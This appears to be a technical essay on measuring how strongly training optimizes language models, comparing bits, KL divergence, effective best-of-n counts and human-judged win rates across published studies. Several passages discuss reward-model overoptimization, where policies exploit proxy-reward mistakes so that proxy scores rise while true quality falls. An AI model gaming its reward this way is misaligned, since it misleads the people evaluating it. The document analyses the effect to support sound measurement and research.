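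Commenters reply that when more bits bring little improvement, the cause is the task and not the measure. If every solution has a value between 0 and 1 and half are worth at least 0.99, even 100 more bits can't achieve much. The reply is fair, but it means that bits alone don't measure how much training has improved the answers. Going from best-of-9 to best-of-99 adds about 3.5 bits. If rewards follow a normal distribution, this raises the mean reward by about one standard deviation, but in the commenters' example it could raise the value of a typical answer by at most 0.01. A report of bits should therefore also give a measure of the improvement in reward.

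MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to make the measure reflect the size of the improvement. Their intuition is that the second-best of three outcomes should count for more bits if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. But utilities, the numbers that express how much an agent values each outcome, have no natural zero or unit, so a measure that changes when someone doubles every utility or adds 10 to all of them is hard to defend.

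One proposal measures each utility from the worst outcome and replaces the share of probability in Yudkowsky's formula with a share of expected utility under the default distribution, namely the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This removes the dependence on utility's arbitrary zero and unit, but the result doesn't match the intuition that motivated the change. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so when there are three outcomes, the best and second-best always account for all of it, and achieving the second-best scores 0 bits.

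They reject the proposal for a different reason, which is that it is sensitive to the worst outcome. Adding a terrible but impossible outcome changes the score of every real one. They say this can push scores arbitrarily low, but under their definition the scores approach Yudkowsky's original ones as the added outcome gets worse. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, the best one scores 0.93 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises that score to 1.58 bits, which is log₂ 3. This sensitivity is still a good reason to reject the measure.

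They also examine an approach by John Wentworth that translates utilities into probabilities. Under it, the extra bits one action has over another equal its extra expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the extra bits. They find no measure that uses utilities and meets their conditions.

One commenter thinks they were looking for the wrong thing, because optimization only means moving up an ordering, and an agent needs utilities only to choose between gambles. But a policy that samples its answers is a gamble. Bagiński (2024), in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, points out that order alone generally can't rank agents whose results are random. For example, if one policy alternates between the 99.9th and 90th percentiles and another always answers at the 99th, the order of the answers doesn't determine which policy is better.

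Bits do allow a comparison, because one can average them. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define the optimization power of an action as the average number of bits over the outcomes it may produce. The alternating policy scores 9.97 and 3.32 bits, which average 6.64, and the constant policy also scores 6.64. But the alternating policy's win rate is 95% and the constant policy's is 99%, which correspond to best-of-n counts of about 19 and 99. The two methods disagree because they weight steps up the ranking differently. On the bit scale, going from the top 10% to the top 1% counts as much as going from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, while in the win rate the first step counts ten times as much as the second.

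Bagiński concludes that converting ranks into bits turns the problem into one of maximizing expected reward, and doubts that the purely ordinal idea is useful. An average rank score for a trained model is therefore no longer purely ordinal, even though it needs only rankings as input, because choosing a logarithm determines how much rare successes count.

To handle chance, Yudkowsky instead suggests ranking plans by expected utility and asking what share of possible plans is at least as good as the chosen one. This would be hard to apply to language models because the base model gives a distribution over answers, but not over the policies one might have trained instead.

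### The choice of reference and ranking

The number of bits also depends on the default distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Any sensible default has to reflect this, and the commenter argues that constructing the right one is basically the entire problem. Another commenter finds it odd that, if the default is an observer's current beliefs, learning how an agent works makes its behaviour seem less optimized. The reply is that the bits measure how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, so knowing about the optimizer should not change the default.

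Much of this difficulty disappears for language models. Bagiński proposes getting the reference probabilities by running a reference agent in place of the one under study, and sampling from the base model does this. Anyone with access to the base model can repeat the measurement, and they don't have to imagine what would happen without the optimizer.

The score also depends on choices such as the checkpoint, the sampling temperature and the prompt. If a more careful prompt lets the base model match an answer once in 8 tries instead of once in 64, the answer's score falls from 6 bits to 3. Both figures are valid, but the 6-bit score includes 3 bits that a user could have obtained by rewording the request.

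The number of bits depends just as much on the criterion used to rank answers. An answer at the 98th percentile by proxy reward but only the 60th by careful judges' ratings has 5.6 bits of optimization under the proxy reward and 1.3 under the judges' ratings.

An evaluator who chooses the ranking after seeing the answer can get almost any score. Yudkowsky asks how one could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips wasn't exactly what some mind wanted. The string scores 30 bits under a ranking that puts it first. In the comments on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raises the similar worry that any behaviour can look like optimization if there are no limits on the preferences one may assume. Yudkowsky answers that assumed preferences must help predict new observations, and that the gain in prediction must outweigh the complexity of describing them.

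Fixing the reward before sampling is a simpler solution, but the problem returns if the evaluator searches through rewards afterwards. For example, ranking one ordinary base-model answer by 1,000 unrelated rewards and reporting only the best result gives an average score of 10.8 bits without any training.

### Effort

Rank scores don't measure the resources used to find an answer. A commenter on *Optimization* observes that, if resource use doesn't count, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. In his post, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used and describes intelligence as efficient optimization.

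Dividing bits by the number of draws is a poor way to measure the efficiency of best-of-n. A single base-model draw has an average rank score of 1.44 bits. Best-of-2 averages 2.16 bits, or 1.08 per draw, and best-of-64 averages 0.11 per draw. By this measure, a single draw with no selection is the most efficient. Bits grow with the logarithm of the number of draws, so the ratio falls as draws are added, however valuable the better answer may be.

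In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a defender of the measure argues that it already accounts for the resources used, provided one scores a complete system with its hardware and deadline. An exhaustive search that runs out of time before finding anything scores nothing. The critic eventually accepts that one can build limits into the environment this way, but adds that someone has to state them, since a ten-minute search and a ten-year search would get different scores.

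Effort is also hard to compare when it is spent at different times. A trained model might match the rank score of best-of-64 with one answer instead of 64, but it has to be trained first. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the machine had to search afresh in every game. If training takes as much compute as generating ten million answers, the trained model uses less compute in total than best-of-64 after about 160,000 uses, but the number of bits is the same however often the model is used.

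Another objection is that solutions with equal bits can require very different abilities. One commenter compares finding the missing number in a sum with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. If one guess in 1,000 would succeed in each case, both solutions score about 10 bits, although the first takes only a subtraction and the second may have no efficient method. Using a capable base model as the reference partly answers this objection, because the model would get the sum right almost every time. A correct sum would then score close to 0 bits, while a solution to the formula would keep most of its score.

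### Luck

A single good answer may be luck, since one base-model answer in 64 scores at least 6 bits and the best of 10,000 averages 14.1 bits. If someone picks an impressive answer from a large set and reports its bits, the figure includes the effect of their own selection as well as the model's.

Averaging over many answers, chosen before anyone sees their scores, quickly solves this problem. A single base-model answer reaches 6.84 bits, the average for best-of-64, about once in 115 draws. Ten base-model answers average at least that much about once in 100 billion tries. Individual best-of-64 scores have a standard deviation of 1.84 bits, so the average of 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.18 bits. This assumes there are enough base-model samples to measure each answer's percentile accurately.

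## How much of a policy's KL divergence its rank accounts for

A policy's KL divergence from the base model is exactly the sum of two parts. The first, which the ranks of the policy's answers account for, is the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model, at the policy's effective count. The second, the *remainder*, is the policy's KL divergence from best-of-n sampling at that count.

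### Splitting the KL divergence

Assume for now that rewards never tie. Best-of-n multiplies the base model's probability of an answer at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). The policy's probability divided by the base model's is therefore the policy's probability divided by best-of-n's, times n·u^(n−1). Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's answers gives

KL from base = KL from best-of-n + log n + (n − 1) × (mean of ln u)

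This holds for any positive n. Now set n to −1 divided by the mean of ln u, which is the maximum-likelihood count. The mean of ln u is then −1/n, and the equation becomes

KL from base = [log n − (n − 1)/n] + KL from best-of-n

The bracketed expression is the usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence, and the last term is the remainder. This n minimizes the remainder, so the share of the KL divergence attributed to rank is the largest that a best-of-n policy can account for.

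A KL divergence is never negative, so the bracket can't exceed the total, and best-of-n has the lowest KL divergence of all policies with a given mean log percentile. A count calculated from KL divergence, such as the 60,000 for a policy 10 nats from its base model, is therefore an upper bound on the count calculated from the mean log percentile.

Threshold selection from the top 20% has a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.609 nats. Its percentiles are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, which gives a mean log percentile of −0.1074 and a count of 9.3. The split is

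1.609 = 1.338 + 0.271

Rank accounts for 83% of the total KL divergence. About half of the remainder arises because best-of-9.3 returns an answer below the 80th percentile 12.5% of the time, while threshold selection never does. The rest arises because threshold selection is equally likely to return any answer above that percentile, while best-of-n favours the top ones. The remainder grows slightly as the threshold gets stricter but never exceeds 1 − log 2, or 0.307 nats.

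### Ties

Breaking ties at random preserves the identity. If an answer beats 90% of base-model samples and ties with another 6%, its percentile is a uniform random draw between 0.90 and 0.96. The base model's percentiles are then uniform, as they would be without ties. The extra random number has the same distribution under both models, so it doesn't change the KL divergence between them.

If each tie counts as half, the bracket can exceed the total KL divergence. For example, if a base model has only one possible answer, training can't change anything, so the KL divergence is 0. But the half-count percentile is always 0.5, which gives a count of 1.44 and a bracket of 0.06 nats.

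With random tie-breaking, even perfect selection can leave a remainder. In the coin example, best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.693 nats from the base model. Rank accounts for 0.488 of this, at an effective count of 3.3, which leaves a remainder of 0.205. The remainder is the KL divergence from best-of-3.3, measured on answers together with their tie-breaking numbers, so on a pass/fail task a remainder alone doesn't show that training changed anything except accuracy.

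### What a large remainder can contain

The remainder collects everything about the policy that differs from best-of-n, and the causes vary a great deal in size.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Count | Rank | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-9 | 1.31 | 9 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Threshold selection, top 20% | 1.61 | 9.3 | 1.34 | 0.27 |
| Exponential weighting of normal rewards, 90% win rate | 1.64 | 7.8 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
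| Best-of-9 with a fixed opening phrase | 8.22 | 9 | 1.31 | 6.91 |
| One fixed answer at the 98th percentile | 13.82 | 49.5 | 2.92 | 10.89 |

The second and third policies select on reward, but they weight samples by reward differently than best-of-n does. Their remainders are under half a nat. The third is the optimal policy for standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so even perfect training can leave a remainder of this size.

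The fourth policy opens every answer with a phrase that the base model uses once in 1,000 answers and that has no effect on the reward. This style change adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence, all of it in the remainder. An evaluator who saw only the KL divergence would calculate a count of about 10,000 instead of 9. Style changes too slight to notice can also add up over a long text. A shift of 0.02 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 200 tokens, which equals the KL divergence of best-of-148.

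The last policy, which always gives the same one-in-a-million answer, has lost all its variety, but milder losses are more typical. For example, if the base model has 50 equally common ways of wording each answer and the policy keeps only one of them, the remainder grows by log 50, or 3.9 nats. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), which trains models to do well when a user takes the best of several answers, cites evidence that gains in single-attempt accuracy usually reduce the variety of a model's answers.

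To separate differently shaped selection from the other causes, one can sort the percentiles into, say, 20 equal bins and compare the policy's share of answers in each bin with best-of-n's. The KL divergence between the two sets of shares measures the difference in shape, and the rest of the remainder comes from differences within bins. This divergence accounts for 0.262 of the 0.271 nats for threshold selection from the top 20%, and none of the 6.91 nats for the policy with the fixed phrase.

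Pooling prompts also inflates the remainder. Suppose again that training does nothing on half the prompts and has the effect of best-of-99 on the other half. The average KL divergence is 1.80 nats. The pooled mean log percentile gives a count of 2, which accounts for only 0.19 nats and leaves a remainder of 1.61. If the count and remainder are calculated separately for each prompt, the average remainder is zero.

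The split between rank and remainder depends on the reward used to rank answers as well as on the policy. For best-of-64 on a proxy reward, rank accounts for all 3.17 nats of KL divergence if the answers are ranked by that proxy. If careful judges rank the same answers and the effective best-of-n count is 3, rank accounts for only 0.43 nats, and the other 2.74 come from changes the judges don't value. Similarly, divergence caused by longer answers counts toward the rank part if the reward model scores longer answers higher, and toward the remainder if it doesn't.

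### The least KL divergence for a given win rate

Best-of-n has the lowest KL divergence of any policy with the same mean log percentile, but people usually report the win rate, which is the mean percentile itself. The policy with the lowest KL divergence for a given win rate is slightly different. It multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(c·u), where u is the answer's percentile and c sets the strength of the selection.

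The proof uses the same algebra. The logarithm of this policy's multiplier is c·u minus a constant, so its average over any policy's answers depends only on that policy's mean percentile. Any policy with the same win rate therefore has a KL divergence equal to the optimum's plus its own KL divergence from the optimum. In nats, the optimum has

mean percentile m = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c
KL = c·m − log[(e^c − 1)/c]

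For a win rate of 90%, c is almost exactly 10 and the KL divergence is 1.303 nats.

| Win rate | Least possible KL | Best-of-n | Threshold selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 0.173 | 0.193 (n = 2) | 0.405 |
| 80% | 0.617 | 0.636 (n = 4) | 0.916 |
| 90% | 1.303 | 1.308 (n = 9) | 1.609 |
| 99% | 3.605 | 3.605 (n = 99) | 3.912 |

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived this optimum and concluded that best-of-n is "essentially optimal". They found the biggest gap in win rate at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point: best-of-2 wins 66.7% of comparisons, and the best policy with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%. The gap looks larger in KL divergence, since best-of-2 has 12% more than its win rate requires, but for n of 9 or more the optimum is hardly better than best-of-n.

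Their result assumes that rewards are continuous and that no two answers have the same reward. To justify this for language models, they prove that point masses lower best-of-n's KL divergence by at most n(n − 1) times the probability that two base-model draws are identical. This bound is half the one Beirami and colleagues give.

The other assumption is that the win rate is the right thing to maximize. Gui and colleagues accept that it would be the wrong goal if the size of a win mattered. If rewards are normally distributed and the KL budget is 1.308 nats, best-of-9 wins 90% of comparisons and raises the mean reward by 1.49 standard deviations. Weighting answers exponentially by the reward wins 87% but raises the mean by 1.62 standard deviations.

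### When best-of-n matches the reward-weighted optimum

Best-of-n also does well at raising the mean reward, which needs a separate explanation. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, compare it with the policy that has the highest mean reward for a given KL divergence. They first show that if a policy stays within the same KL budget and its mean reward is ε below the optimum, it is within α·ε nats of the optimal policy, where α is the strength of the exponential weighting. The algebra is the same as before, with the reward in place of the log percentile.

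They then show that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by the number of tokens, tends to zero as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the language model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens. It also requires the number of samples to grow exponentially with length, as n = e^(mδ) for m tokens and a budget of δ nats per token. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 samples.

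The theorem shows only that the gap per token vanishes. The total gap could still grow like the logarithm of the length, so the theorem doesn't prove that the two distributions become the same. For short texts, they can't be the same. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes two tokens, and the best token has probability 0.2 at each position. Under best-of-2, each position has this token 33% of the time. The optimal policy keeps the two positions independent, so at that rate it would produce the best token at both positions 11% of the time, while best-of-2 does so only 7.8% of the time.

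*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* removes the independence assumption. It proves the same per-token result for models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, provided the reward is still a sum of local scores. The condition on the reward is probably the less realistic of the two, because a reward model scores a whole answer, and a single wrong step can make the rest worthless.

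The same paper also proves when the two policies are identical for a single draw without ties. Sessa and colleagues had shown that they coincide if the reward is the log percentile, and the paper proves that this is the only case, apart from shifting or rescaling the reward. This requires the rewards of base-model answers to have an upper limit b, and the share of answers scoring below l to fall exponentially as l moves down from b. Normal rewards don't have this distribution, so the normal example in the table above has a remainder.

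This may explain a result that Yang and colleagues call striking. They generated random base models and random rewards over more than 1,000 possible answers, and the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten answers, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Their rewards were logarithms of random probabilities. If they made those probabilities the easiest way, by rescaling uniform random numbers, the rewards had almost exactly the one distribution for which the two policies coincide. We could then conclude little from the experiment about rewards from real reward models.

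### Policies trained to imitate best-of-n

Several methods train a model to produce in a single sample what best-of-n would select from n samples. These models are useful for checking the conversion because their designers choose n. A model that imitated best-of-n perfectly would have an effective count of n, and its rank would account for all of its KL divergence.

| Target n | Win rate if perfect | KL if perfect (nats) |
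|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 |

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimize the policy's KL divergence from best-of-n, which is the second term of the identity at the target n. They also derive a simpler objective to maximize:

(n − 1) × (mean of ln u) − KL from base

They present it as a lower bound on the negative of that KL divergence. By the identity, the two differ by exactly log n when there are no point masses. Since log n is a constant, both objectives have the same best policy. Models trained on either one performed almost equally well. In the simpler form, n sets how heavily the log percentile is weighted relative to the KL penalty, so a higher target doesn't need more samples.

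The first experiment with variational best-of-n trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, using target values of n from 1 to 512. It also tested PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), DPO (which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers) and the BoNBoN method of Gui and colleagues. Of the trained models that no other trained model beat on both win rate and KL divergence, half came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO and 4% each from PPO and BoNBoN. Real best-of-n sampling did better than all of them, so variational best-of-n imitated it imperfectly.

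The second experiment was on summarization, and its target n is uncertain. Amini and colleagues give n = 100, but they list a penalty weight of 0.05 for both variational best-of-n and PPO, which by their own conversion gives n = 1/0.05 + 1 = 21. Perfect imitation of best-of-21 would win 95.5% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 2.09 nats. Best-of-n again had the highest win rates. The variational model came closest to it overall, clearly beating PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matching PPO at higher ones.

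The method also needs accurate percentiles. Amini and colleagues estimated them from 200 base-model samples per prompt in the summarization experiment. In the film-review experiment, they had found that estimates from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600 on all 5,000 prompts. But their test compares whole distributions and is barely sensitive to differences in the top 1%, where more than half of best-of-100's answers lie. With a target of 100, misplacing a top answer by one rank in 200 changes its training reward by about half a nat.

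BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimizes a weighted average of two KL divergences. The first is from the policy to best-of-n, as in the variational method, and penalizes answers that best-of-n would rarely give. The second averages over best-of-n's answers and penalizes the policy for giving any of them low probability. Minimizing the second amounts to ordinary training on best-of-n's answers. In summarization tests with n set to 4, 8 and 16, weighting the two equally kept both low. Training only on best-of-n's answers gave the policy a clearly lower mean log percentile.

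The practical version, J-BOND, uses the repeated best-of-2 steps already described, so it has no fixed target. To save computation, it estimates an answer's rank from two samples drawn from the reference copy, or *anchor*. The answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it loses to both and 0 otherwise. This reward is cruder than the log percentile but gives nearly the same result. The ideal policy for it wins 67.6% of comparisons with the anchor, which corresponds to a count of 2.09 instead of 2.

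When Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, a Google model, in this way, its KL divergence from the starting model rose linearly. Repeated best-of-2 would produce a linear rise, since each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats, but so would a steady drift in style. The KL curve alone therefore doesn't show that n was doubling.

Another of their experiments compared two anchors for training Gemma 7B. One was reset to the current model every 50 steps, and the other followed the model smoothly as a moving average. The mean reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL divergence was significantly lower with the moving average. If equal rewards meant roughly equal percentiles, nearly all of the extra divergence in the other run was in the remainder that rank doesn't account for, and came from changes to the model that didn't raise its reward.

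BoNBoN learns from the best and the worst of n answers. One part of its loss makes the best answer more likely. The other looks at how much training has raised the log-probability of each answer and pushes the difference between best and worst towards a fixed value. That value is the average difference under true best-of-n:

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is 18.15 nats. The second part of the loss uses this value as its target for every set of answers. Under real best-of-8, the difference varies from one set to the next and is close to zero when all eight answers are excellent. The exact minimum of the second part is therefore some other policy, so Gui and colleagues' statement that both parts have best-of-n as their solution isn't quite true.

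The BoNBoN paper tested its method on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using dialogue and summarization tasks and a best-of-8 target. In the dialogue examples it prints, the BoNBoN model had a win rate of around 85%, which converts to an effective best-of-n count of 5.7. A policy needs a KL divergence of at least 0.90 nats from the base model to win that often.

Each part of the loss failed when used alone. Training only on the best answers barely improved the model. Training only on the differences between better and worse answers let the model make both less likely, as long as the worse one fell further, and the lost probability went mostly to very long answers. DPO and IPO, a similar method, nearly doubled the length of answers at win rates comparable to BoNBoN's.

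Gui and colleagues add that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these changes in length, and they doubt that it tracks the changes people notice. A change in length always contributes to the exact KL divergence, but it may add very little. If one base-model answer in ten is at least twice the average length, a policy that gives only those answers can have a KL divergence of just 2.3 nats from the base model. A remainder of that size might come from a conspicuous change like this one, or from hundreds of word choices that no reader would notice.

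### Later methods

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to a live voice assistant, which can't use best-of-n because it would have to finish every candidate before speaking. The developers took the turns that their scoring model rated lowest, sampled alternatives, and trained on the best and worst of them with DPO. They compared this with several other losses, including one that adds a likelihood term for the winning answer, much as BoNBoN does. Because the training concentrates on turns where the model did badly, no single target n describes it across ordinary conversations.

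A different approach still uses best-of-n after training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a version that applies the loss to the answer best-of-n picks from the trained model's samples. *The Best of N Worlds* has a similar aim and extends it to training on answers from an earlier version of the model.

Training like this favors varied answers, so a count based on single answers may understate the improvement. It is fairer to measure the answer that the whole procedure returns. If the best of 16 answers from the trained model ranks like the best of 80 from the base model, each draw from the trained model is worth five from the base model, even if a single answer ranks like the best of only two or three.

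## What measurements on trained language models give

Researchers have published KL divergences for many trained models, win rates against the base model for fewer, and percentiles among base-model answers for almost none. Effective best-of-n counts calculated from KL divergence reach thousands or even hundreds of millions, while those calculated from people's preferences are often around 2.

### Counts from KL divergence

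In their OpenAI post, Hilton and Gao equated 10 nats of reinforcement learning with an n of about 60,000, then warned that "not all nats are equal".

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper, shows how much this warning matters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started with a model trained on human-written summaries, then used PPO to raise its reward-model score, with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The last column below converts their KL figures into counts.

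| Parameters | Penalty weight | KL (nats) | n with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 3.8 | 120 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.07 | 9.4 | 33,000 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 14.0 | 3.3 million |
| 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 18.0 | 180 million |
| 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 19.0 | 490 million |

The policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats share a starting model and a reward model. Halving the penalty weight from 0.10 to 0.05 therefore multiplied the apparent count by about four million. Best-of-512, at 5.2 nats, was the furthest from its starting model among the best-of-n policies that supplied training data for the reward models. A separate test went up to best-of-2,048, or about 6.6 nats.

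The counts in the last column are upper limits, because best-of-n has the lowest KL divergence for a given mean log percentile. Stiennon and colleagues also found direct evidence that PPO's true counts were lower. When a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy had the same mean reward, human labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence from the starting model.

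In an extreme case, the team optimized against an earlier version of the reward model until one policy was 250 nats from its starting model, which converts to an n of about 10^109. Labelers preferred summaries from lightly optimized policies to the starting model's, but this preference fell as optimization continued, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with their judgments.

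Sampling temperature also complicates the comparison with best-of-n. Best-of-n chose among summaries sampled at temperature 0.7, so the formula gives its divergence from the supervised model at that temperature. If the PPO figures use temperature 1, as is common, they also include any general narrowing of the model's word choices, which lowering the temperature would produce without any training.

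### Gold and proxy reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues systematically compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

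With d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gold score followed two different curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β determines how quickly further optimization cancels it. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted later results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near zero KL divergence, where its slope approaches infinity.

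The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's score at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 2.5 nats, best-of-32 would have the highest gold score and best-of-60,000 would be no better than the base model. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to the base model's score at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to start lowering it. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its divergence grows only like log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

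"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence is useful for tracking optimization within one method but shouldn't be used to compare its amount between methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing KL divergence.

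### Proxy score as the alternative

The paper suggests the proxy score as another measure of optimization, since both methods directly target it. The gold scores of the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence.

The mean-reward method converts a proxy score into a count by finding the n for which best-of-n reaches the trained policy's proxy score. This count can be far below the one from KL divergence. At high KL divergence, proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Suppose reinforcement learning gains half as much proxy score per unit of d as best-of-n does. A policy at 10 nats then has the proxy score of a best-of-n policy at 2.5 nats, and its count is 32 instead of 60,000. If it gains three-quarters as much, the count is about 750. These ratios are only illustrations, but they show that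 gaining modestly less proxy score per unit of d greatly lowers the count.

The proxy score measures how far training has raised the quantity it optimized, and style changes that the proxy doesn't reward don't affect it. But it also includes gains from exploiting the proxy's mistakes. In the experiments, adding a KL penalty let reinforcement learning reach a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty would therefore have raised the effective best-of-n count without improving the answers.

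Policies with equal proxy scores could have different gold scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

### People as judges

WebGPT reports win rates against the correct base model. Nakano and colleagues had people compare answers from their largest model, which was trained on human demonstrations, with answers from two improved versions of it. One version used best-of-64, with a reward model choosing the answer, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model.

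| Policy | Preferred over the base model | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 68% | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 1.4 |

Best-of-64 should win 64 out of 65 comparisons, or about 98%, when judged by the reward model's ranking. Although the actual count is known to be 64, the effective count calculated from people's choices is 2.1.

The reinforcement-learning policy did worse still, possibly because it had one attempt per question instead of 64. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from the base model and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on the answers that reinforcement learning produced. Nakano and colleagues report that tuning the base model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the reinforcement-learning model. A count against the untuned baseline would therefore have been higher for the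 same policy.

Two things can reduce best-of-64's count from 64 to 2.1. The reward model may choose answers that aren't really better, and people may fail to recognise the better answer in a pair. If judges pick the better answer with probability a, and the policy's answer is truly better with probability w, then

reported win rate = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Even if the policy's answer is always better, the reported win rate is only a. Judges who are right 75% of the time can therefore never report a win rate above 75%, or a count above 3. Solving the formula for w removes the effect of their mistakes:

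| Judges' accuracy | Best-of-64, corrected count | Reinforcement learning, corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 19 | 2.3 |
| 68.6% | 64 | 2.5 |

If the judges were right only 68.6% of the time, their mistakes would explain the entire shortfall and the reward model could be perfect. Ruling this out requires measuring the judges' reliability separately from the win rate.

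In the summarization project, two labelers comparing the same pair of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model agreed 68.6% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, this agreement rate would imply that each labeler was right about 80% of the time, because two such labelers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

If WebGPT's judges were 80% accurate, the corrected count for best-of-64 would be 4.0. The imperfect reward model would then account for the fall from 64 to 4, and judging mistakes for the fall from 4 to 2.1. This estimate is rough because judging web-based answers differs from judging summaries. Judges are also more accurate when one answer is much better than the other, and if they were more than 80% accurate on WebGPT's pairs, the reward model would account for more of the shortfall.

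Collecting several votes per pair raises the ceiling on the measured count. If three independent judges are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, and the measured count can reach 5.4. In the summarization data, single labelers agreed with the researchers on 78% of pairs, and groups of labelers on 84%.

Comparisons can also become harder as a model improves. Two labelers agreed on 71% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but on only about 60% (standard error 6 points) of pairs from its PPO-trained successor. If the PPO-trained model became the base for another round of training, the same judges might report a smaller gain than they would have earlier.

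### How an imperfect reward model lowers the count

In a simple model from Gao and colleagues, an imperfect reward model can reduce the count even if the judge makes no mistakes. They assume that the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for true reward and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances.

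If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.5. Best-of-64 by the proxy then wins about 81% of comparisons on true reward, an effective count of roughly 4, which is close to the corrected WebGPT figure. Best-of-60,000 uses nearly a thousand times as many draws, but its effective count is only about 17, roughly four times as high.

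This model still overestimates true reward for very large n, because it predicts that true reward always rises with proxy reward. The gold scores in the experiments eventually fell, so the errors of real proxies must differ from simple normal noise, at least among the highest-scoring answers.

A second reward model can replace human judges more cheaply, but it may also fail. Nakano and colleagues trained a separate one on different data and found that it predicted people's preferences well for best-of-n when no reinforcement learning was used against a reward model. Two reward models trained on similar data could make the same mistakes, and a policy that had learned to exploit those mistakes would get too high a count from both.

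### Win rates against another opponent

Many published win rates compare a policy with a model other than its base model. Sriraman and Block point out that AlpacaEval-style evaluations, which test chat answers automatically, often use a strong model such as GPT-4 as the opponent. A 50% win rate against GPT-4 therefore doesn't mean training had no effect.

If the base model has faced the same opponent as the trained model, two methods can give a rough effective n. The first treats beating the opponent as a pass/fail task and computes ln(1 − s)/ln(1 − p), where p is the base model's win rate and s is the trained model's. If the judge is consistent, the result is a lower bound on the n for which best-of-n by that judge would match the trained model's average. The second assumes the Bradley–Terry model and divides the trained model's odds of winning by the base model's.

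In the summarization study, people preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Relative to that larger model, the PPO model has an effective best-of-n count of 1.7 by the first method and 2.1 by the second. Its count relative to its own, smaller starting model is probably higher, but these preferences are no evidence for the 180 million calculated from its KL divergence.

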